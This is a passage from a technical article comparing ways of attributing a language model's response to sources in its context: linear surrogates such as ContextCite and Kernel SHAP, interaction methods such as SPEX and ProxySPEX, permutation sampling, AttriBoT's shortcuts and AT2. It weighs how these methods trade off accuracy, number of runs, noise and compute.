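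Attributing both sentences together avoids this problem, since their log-probabilities add up and the birth year still depends on the context. One can also attribute the earlier sentence separately and trace the age through it by hand. The same problem should arise when a model writes out its reasoning before its answer. The answer may follow almost entirely from the reasoning, so attributing only the answer would give every document a score near zero.

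### Testing the fit on held-out ablations

A user can't tell from the scores alone whether a linear model fits. To check this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest computing the LDS for each response on a few random ablations held out from the fit.

A low LDS is a reason not to rely on the scores, but the check needs a reasonable number of ablations. If the scores had no predictive value, the LDS would still typically differ from zero by chance, by about 0.38 over eight ablations and 0.18 over 32. To avoid that many extra runs, a user can leave out one part of the existing runs at a time, as Witter and colleagues do to measure residuals.

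Held-out ablations can also miss the failure that Cohen-Wang and colleagues worry about most. Suppose a context contains five copies of a fact, and the surrogate is fitted on 32 ablations and checked on eight others. In 28% of cases, none of the 40 ablations removes all five copies. The surrogate then correctly predicts the same value for every ablated context. The LDS is undefined because the values are all the same, and a user who checked only the prediction errors would find none.

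Checking the fit's prediction for the empty context is a more sensitive test for repetition, and it takes one run. With five copies, even a linear fit based on every subset predicts 0.81 for the empty context, where the true value is 0. If no run removed all the copies, the fit predicts 1. For five sources that are all necessary, the full context is the better check, because the best fit predicts 0.19 and the true value is 1. A large error for either context shows that the scores don't account for the difference the whole context makes. It doesn't prove that sources repeat or depend on each other, since a model might behave oddly without any context.

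### Adding pairs to the regression

A richer surrogate can represent the relations that single scores hide. The simplest extension adds a score for each pair of sources. For sources i and j and a set T of others, the pair's joint effect is

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

This is the effect of adding both sources minus the effects of adding each separately. A negative value indicates redundancy, and a positive value indicates that the two sources together supply something that neither supplies alone. The Shapley interaction index averages this difference over all sets T, giving every size of T the same total weight.

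For the three two-document games, a surrogate with a pair term fits v exactly and tells the cases apart:

| Relation between the two documents | Effect of each | Effect of the pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Each supplies half of the answer | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| The response needs both | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) estimates the interaction index with a sequence of weighted regressions. The method runs the model on a sample of contexts and fits the Shapley values as Kernel SHAP does. It then subtracts this fit's predictions from the measured values and fits the pair scores to what remains, using different weights. Further rounds can add groups of three or more, and all rounds use the same model runs. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the pair scores converge to the exact index, but for larger groups they rely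 on a conjecture they checked numerically.

KernelSHAP-IQ was tested on several models, including DistilBERT on film reviews. In one review, the pair "never" and "forget" accounted for most of the positive judgement, although "forget" alone pointed towards a negative one. On the two regression models for tabular data, KernelSHAP-IQ clearly beat three sampling-based estimators. On DistilBERT, it only did about as well as the best of them, SVARM-IQ, at estimating pairs, but did better for groups of three. In this one test, fitting a model therefore had no clear advantage over sampling for pairs of tokens.

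The number of pairs limits the method. Ten documents give 10 single effects and 45 pairs, or 55 coefficients, which 100 runs could be enough to determine. A context of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs, so least squares would need more than 5,000 runs.

### Finding a few large interactions

SPEX searches for important interactions without listing all the possible ones. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that only a few interactions are large and that these seldom involve more than about five sources. The method works roughly as follows:

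1. Choose contexts in a pattern that sorts all possible interaction terms into 256 groups and reveals the sum of the terms in each group. Because few terms are large, many groups contain only one large term.
2. Repeat the pattern with some sources switched from kept to removed or the other way round. A term changes sign if it contains an odd number of the switched sources, so the sign changes over several repetitions identify its members. An error-correcting code, like those that engineers use to send messages over noisy channels, determines which sources to switch, so that a few misleading results don't matter.
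3. Subtract the terms found so far, which may leave a single large term in other groups, and continue until no more appear.

SPEX predicted model outputs up to about 20% more faithfully than methods that score sources separately, in tests on films, Wikipedia articles and reading-comprehension questions. Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness by R², the share of the variance that the surrogate explains on random ablations, using 10,000 ablations per example. They also checked whether the interactions make sense by using Hotpot QA, where people have marked the sentences that each answer needs. For a context of 128 sentences, the largest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. The two-step questions of Nematov and colleagues need a joint score like this, because it includes the first step even if that step has little effect alone.

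For 100 sources and interactions among up to five of them, SPEX needs around 20,000 runs, far more than the numbers considered so far. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this about tenfold by exploiting a regularity in the interactions. If three sources have a large joint term, the pairs among them usually do too. In 20 examples each of sentiment analysis and image captioning, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one member from a large interaction were also among the largest.

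Boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, are good at learning such patterns. ProxySPEX fits them to uniformly random ablations, converts them into an exact list of interaction terms and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough in two of the tests. This approach suits the games with m copies or m necessary sources well, because every group within the m sources has a term of the same size.

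Butler and colleagues set the number of runs to between two and eight times d log₂ d:

| Sources | d log₂ d × 2 | d log₂ d × 8 | Coefficients in a regression with all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 266 | 55 |
| 32 | 320 | 1,280 | 528 |
| 100 | 1,329 | 5,315 | 5,050 |

The ProxySPEX paper compares its method with LASSO on four datasets. Two of them, Hotpot QA (64 to 128 sentences per context) and DROP (256 to 512 words), used Llama models with 8 billion parameters. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful on average. Its lead grew with the number of model runs, because LASSO stopped improving once it had reached the best linear fit. The comparison supports using interaction models when hundreds or thousands of runs are possible, but it doesn't cover the 32 runs that ContextCite typically uses.

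Modeling interactions also improved the choice of which sources to remove. A linear model selects the sources with the highest individual scores, while ProxySPEX searches for the group whose joint removal should change the output most. In a test with the largest budget, the groups ProxySPEX chose had over 20% more influence on the output than those chosen by individual scores. Redundancy among sources could explain this, since removing one copy has little effect unless the others are removed too.

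Butler and colleagues leave SHAP out of this comparison because it had a negative R² in the earlier SPEX experiments, meaning that it predicted worse than a constant equal to the average. But Shapley values can have a negative R² and still identify the sources that matter. In the game with five copies, the exact Shapley values have an R² of −7.9, compared with 0.16 for the best linear fit, yet they rank the copies above all other sources and give them the whole effect. Their R² is low because the Shapley surrogate has to match v for the empty context, so it predicts only 0.4 when two of the five copies are present, although v is already 1.

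ProxySPEX's trees do poorly when a large interaction has no large subgroups, and a list of 200 terms is harder to read than a ranking of sentences. No surrogate can learn about repetition that doesn't show up in its runs. In a context of 100 sentences with ten copies of a fact, only one or two of 1,329 uniform ablations would remove all ten copies, compared with about 23% of Kernel SHAP's draws. For heavily repeated facts, the choice of ablations can therefore matter more than the choice of surrogate.

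## When the surrogate loses its lead over sampling

Repeated or interdependent sources can make any linear surrogate a poor fit. Even when the fit is good, the surrogate's lead over sampling depends on the number of runs, how precisely the user can measure v, and how much compute each run takes.

### Too few runs for the sources that matter

Ordinary least squares has no unique solution with fewer than d + 1 runs. With slightly more than d + 1, the scores are unstable because there are few extra runs to average out the errors.

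The earlier approximate calculation put the variance of a regression score at about 4σ²/(n − d), where σ² is the variance of the part of v that a linear model misses. Permutation sampling has no such problem just above d runs. One complete order gives an average variance of 4kσ²/d if all interactions have order k, and each further order reduces it. For a context of 32 sentences, the variances in units of σ² are roughly:

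| Runs | Complete orders | Least squares | Permutation sampling, k = 2 | Permutation sampling, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 48 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 96 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Between about d and 1.5d runs, a single random order can beat an unpenalized regression. Below d runs, neither method can score every source, so a user has to rely on LASSO.

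The number of runs limits how many sources LASSO can pick out. As a rough rule, n must exceed 2k log d, where k is now the number of equally important sources. By this rule, LASSO can pick out about three of 100 sentences with 32 runs, and about 28 with 256. If the sources are the words of a 400-word passage, it can pick out two or three with 32 runs and about 21 with 256.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with single words as sources, on 1,000 DROP examples with responses from Llama-3-8B. It still matched or beat the baselines, although its linear datamodeling score (LDS) was lower. The researchers suggest the score may be lower because word scores are less sparse or because words depend more strongly on each other. For example, the number 26 in a match report means little once an ablation has removed the words "yard field goal" after it.

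The published examples give some support to the idea that word scores are less sparse than sentence scores. For a statement about a 26-yard field goal, the word "26" scored 7.28, the third-highest word 2.71 and the eighth 0.77. In the sentence-level example about Antarctica, the third-highest score was only 5% of the highest. But in another DROP example, about a scoreless quarter, the top three word scores were 14.1, 7.09 and 1.54, so that response seems to have depended mainly on two words. The second of these words came from a passage about a different scoreless quarter.

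More runs help if many words matter, but they can't make a linear model represent interactions. To tell which problem they have, a user can fit the surrogate to 64, 128 and 256 runs and compute the LDS on the same held-out ablations each time. If the LDS keeps rising, the surrogate needed more runs. If it levels off at a low value, interactions are the more likely cause. LASSO did level off in the tests by Butler and colleagues, which included words from DROP, so interactions between words probably account for at least part of the problem.

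A second check, which needs no extra runs, is to split the existing runs into two halves, fit each half separately and compare the top-ranked sources. If the two lists have little in common, the scores are mostly noise. The test is somewhat strict because each fit uses only half the runs, but a ranking that is similar in both halves is probably stable.

### Large budgets and different targets

As the number of runs grows, Kernel SHAP without a LASSO penalty converges to the Shapley values for any v, so sampling does not necessarily overtake it.

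As the number of samples grows, ContextCite's estimates converge to Banzhaf values, shrunk slightly by its penalty. If the user wants Shapley values, ContextCite's error therefore levels off near the difference between Banzhaf and Shapley values, while permutation sampling's error continues to fall towards zero.

We can estimate when the lines cross. Suppose a group of m sources raises v by 1 when all are present and does nothing otherwise. In each random order, one member of the group gets the whole effect, so the variance of a member's marginal contribution is (1/m)(1 − 1/m). Dividing this by the squared gap between the Shapley and Banzhaf values gives the number of orders after which sampling is more accurate than even a perfectly estimated Banzhaf value:

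| Sources in the group | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Orders needed | Runs, 10 documents | Runs, 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | never | never | never |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 32 | 290 | 3,170 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 12 | 110 | 1,190 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 9 | 83 | 893 |

The true crossing points come earlier than these estimates, because ContextCite also has sampling error. The estimates still suggest why Nematov and colleagues saw no crossing with ten documents and at most 100 runs. Sampling could have caught up within 100 runs only if large groups of documents had dominated the response. With 100 sentences, sampling would need far more runs to catch up than most users would make.

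With ten documents, the range of run counts above the crossing point is also small, since 1,024 runs are enough to compute exact Shapley values. Musco and Witter point out that a version of Kernel SHAP that draws subsets with replacement can stay inaccurate even after more than 2^d draws, because it may repeat some subsets and never run others.

One extra run helps to detect the gap. If no interaction involves more than two sources, ContextCite's scores should add up to the logit for the full context minus the logit for the empty one, apart from sampling error and the penalty. If five sources have an effect only when all five are present, the total will miss about 69% of that effect. A large shortfall therefore suggests that the scores aren't Shapley values. A matching total is weaker evidence that they are, since the shortfalls from two groups with opposite effects can cancel.

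None of this matters to a user who wants to predict the effect of random ablations. The equally weighted fit estimates the right values for that purpose, while a Shapley sampler converges to different ones.

### Noisy values

So far, v has been exact apart from rounding. *AttriBoT* reports that reusing stored computations changes the scores slightly, because rounding errors accumulate differently, but hardly affects which sources rank highest.

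Some interfaces return only generated text, without the probability of a given response. A user can then have the model write a new answer from each ablated context and record 1 if it agrees with the original and 0 if it doesn't. The average of many such results estimates the probability of agreement. This value function differs from the probability of the exact response because different wordings can express the same answer, and someone has to decide what counts as agreement.

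If the probability of agreement is p, a single output has a variance of p(1 − p), which can be as large as 0.25. Taking logarithms is awkward, since the logarithm of zero is undefined and a user who sees no agreement in five outputs can't tell a probability of 0.1 from one of 0.001. Using the probability itself as v is simpler.

Now suppose that each recorded value has an independent error with variance τ². In a regression on uniformly random contexts, this error simply adds to what the linear model misses, so the variance of a score becomes

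4(σ² + τ²) / n

A marginal contribution is the difference between two recorded values, so its variance increases by 2τ². Permutation sampling measures each source about n/d times, which leaves

2dτ² / n

of noise in its score. For a large number of runs, the variance due to measurement noise, multiplied by n/τ², is about:

| Method | 10 sources | 32 sources | 100 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted regression | 4 | 4 | 4 |
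| Kernel SHAP | 5.1 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Permutation sampling | 20 | 64 | 200 |

Measurement noise increases the surrogate's lead over permutation sampling. Permutation sampling subtracts one run from another, which cancels most of v but not the independent errors, so the regression's reuse of every run becomes a much larger advantage. Kernel SHAP gains less than an equally weighted regression because fewer of its contexts contain exactly one of two given sources.

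Suppose one of ten documents raises the probability of the right answer from 0.3 to 0.9, and the other nine have no effect. With 100 outputs, an irrelevant document's score has a standard deviation of about 0.08 under the equally weighted regression and 0.17 under permutation sampling. Both methods would find the important document, but with permutation sampling, a second document that raised the probability by 0.15 would be hard to distinguish from the irrelevant ones.

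The table leaves out the empty and full contexts. Kernel SHAP requires its fit to match both exactly, so any error in these two values directly changes the total score, and it is worth running each of them several times. For the other contexts, if the number of outputs is fixed, trying a new context each time is better than repeating an old one. With r outputs per context and N outputs in total, the regression's variance is 4(rσ² + τ²)/N, which is smallest when r is 1. Repeats make sense if they take much less compute than new contexts.

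Noise makes the surrogate less accurate in absolute terms. LASSO may set a weak source's score to zero, or give a nonzero score to a source whose presence happened to correlate with the noise. Musco and Witter found that Leverage SHAP's improvement over Kernel SHAP was especially large when the values were noisy or there were few runs relative to the number of features. Both methods fit a regression, so this result doesn't show how regression compares with sampling.

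*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) used Kernel SHAP with only the models' text output. The sources were 100 adjectives that an instruction could include, and v was 1 if the model picked the correct letter in a multiple-choice question and 0 otherwise. The main experiment covered five models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and tested 200 combinations of adjectives on each of 285 questions, for a total of 57,000 calls per model.

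Two hundred runs are not many more than the minimum least squares needs for 100 sources, and Malmqvist acknowledges that the estimates for adjectives of middling importance were noisier. The ten highest-ranked adjectives for each model all passed a significance test, but the ranking used the same data as the test, which makes the test easier to pass.

A follow-up tested two models, phi-3 and Llama-3-70B, on a second benchmark. For both, the ranking of the adjectives had almost no correlation with the ranking from the first benchmark (0.002 and 0.019). Malmqvist concludes that the influential words depend on the task, but rankings made up mostly of noise would also be uncorrelated. For phi-3, the top ten adjectives accounted for only 13% of the total absolute effect on either benchmark. If all 100 adjectives were equally influential, any ten would account for 10%. Repeating the experiment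 on the same questions with new combinations of adjectives would distinguish between the two explanations.

A user can measure τ², the variance from noise, by running the model 20 times on one context, and then compare the spread of the results with the surrogate's prediction errors. If the two are similar, noise is the main problem and more runs will help. If the prediction errors are much larger, the surrogate is missing interactions.

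### Runs that don't all cost the same

Comparing methods by their number of runs assumes that every run takes the same amount of computation and that waiting time doesn't matter. With enough hardware, ContextCite can run its 32 ablations in parallel and finish in little more than the time of one. Truncated Monte Carlo can process several orders in parallel, but with 100 sources, each order could still take up to 99 sequential runs. Truncation can therefore reduce computation but still make the user wait longer.

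Caching has the opposite effect. A language model processes text from left to right, so if two contexts begin with the same sentences, software can reuse the stored intermediate results for those sentences and process only the rest. The computation saved depends on how long the shared beginning is.

In permutation sampling, each context is the previous one with a single source added. Everything before the new source, on average about half of the text, stays the same. Random ablations share much less, because two contexts whose sources are chosen by coin toss usually differ within the first two or three sources, and the model must recompute everything after that point.

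For sources of equal length, with the query placed after the context, the share of context processing that caching could avoid is:

| | 10 documents | 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 32 random ablations, sharing every common beginning | 39% | 4% |
| One random order, each context reusing the previous one | 41% | 49% |

With ten documents, caching saves about the same amount of computation for both methods, because 32 contexts inevitably overlap in their first few documents. With 100 sentences, caching nearly halves the computation for a random order but saves almost nothing for the surrogate. The surrogate's advantage is at most about a factor of two when all interactions are pairwise, so efficient caching could cancel it on long contexts. If interactions involve more than two sources, the surrogate should keep some of its lead.

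These are theoretical limits, and actual savings are smaller. In leave-one-out scoring, caching should also halve the computation, but *AttriBoT* measured a speedup of about 1.6 times instead of two. In a random order, each run must also wait for the results it reuses from the previous context, so fewer runs can happen in parallel. Leave-one-out runs don't have to wait for each other because they can all reuse the results from one run on the full context.

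To compare how much compute the methods use, a user should count the tokens processed or measure the time instead of counting runs. Even without caching, the compute per run depends on context length. A leave-one-out run processes nearly the whole context, while a random ablation processes about half of it, so 32 leave-one-out runs take about as much compute as 64 random ablations.

### AttriBoT's shortcuts

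AttriBoT combines caching with two ways of approximating leave-one-out scores more cheaply. One is to score large blocks first and look inside only the most important. Take 100 sentences in ten paragraphs of equal length:

1. Remove each paragraph in turn, which takes ten runs on 90 sentences each.
2. Keep the two paragraphs whose removal lowered the response's probability most, and discard the rest.
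3. Remove each of the remaining 20 sentences in turn, which takes 20 runs on 19 sentences each.

This method processes 1,280 sentences instead of the 9,900 that exact scoring requires. It works if the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' leave-one-out scores. On Hotpot QA, with Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation between the two was 0.97. A paragraph could still fail the first step if one of its sentences supported the response and another counted against it, because their effects would cancel.

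The other shortcut is to calculate the scores for the large model's response with a smaller model from the same family. The leave-one-out scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model, and a 1-billion-parameter model still reached 0.88. A small model from a different family worked somewhat less well. A user can also shorten the list of candidate sources with the small model and score those that remain with the large one. When the 8-billion-parameter model was used to keep ten candidates, they included 85% of the sources with unusually high scores under the large model.

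Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out scoring more than 300 times faster, and about 30 times faster than generating the response. *AttriBoT* compares them with ContextCite on three question-answering datasets and reports that their scores are equally faithful and take orders of magnitude less computation. It measures faithfulness by how well each method recovers the sources with unusually high exact leave-one-out scores. ContextCite estimates a different quantity, which accounts for part of its error on this measure.

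Part of the speed advantage also comes from the choice of model. A user could also run ContextCite's 32 ablations on a small model, and could fit a surrogate to paragraphs first and then to the sentences in the highest-scoring ones. Fitting in stages would ease the shortage of runs too, because each fit would have only 10 or 20 coefficients. The comparison shows that ContextCite on a large model takes a lot of compute to find the sources whose individual removal matters most, but not that leave-one-out scoring beats a fitted model when both use the same shortcuts.

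Hotpot QA also has human annotations of the important passages, made independently of leave-one-out scores. At the 300-fold speedup, AttriBoT's precision against these annotations was only 10% lower than that of exact leave-one-out scoring.

### One surrogate for many responses

ContextCite starts again for every response. AT2, the method that *Learning to Attribute with Attention* proposes, fits one surrogate that works for many responses. It uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. A language model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and some follow the relevant text much more closely than others. AT2 learns a coefficient θ for each head, and the score of source i is

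Σ over all heads h of θₕ × (average over the response tokens of the attention that head h pays to source i)

AT2 learns its coefficients, θ, from 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples. It adjusts θ to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the sources kept in each ablation and the measured logits. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, this takes about 64,000 runs, or over 60 per coefficient. A single long context rarely gets that many runs per source.

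After training, scoring a new response needs no ablations and takes less than half the time of one run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. Compared with 32 runs per response, training saves time overall after about 2,000 responses. Someone who checks only an occasional doubtful answer would be better off with ContextCite, which does no computation until the user asks for a score.

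The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four datasets of news summaries and questions, with 400 examples each. AT2 did about as well as separate surrogates fitted to many ablations, as measured by the top-5 log-probability drop and the LDS. A simple average over all heads did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, so the learned coefficients matter. Training on a general set of instructions worked about as well as training on the task itself, and coefficients learned from single tokens also worked for sentences.

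AT2 needs access to attention weights, so it can't be used through interfaces that return only text or probabilities. It removes a source by making the model ignore the source's tokens, whereas ContextCite deletes them, so the two methods have different value functions. AT2's training ablations keep each token with probability ½, so it learns to predict effects when about half the text is missing, and a user who needs Shapley values would have to train it on a different target. The tests compare a shared surrogate with separate ones, but they don't compare surrogate fitting with sampling over random orders.
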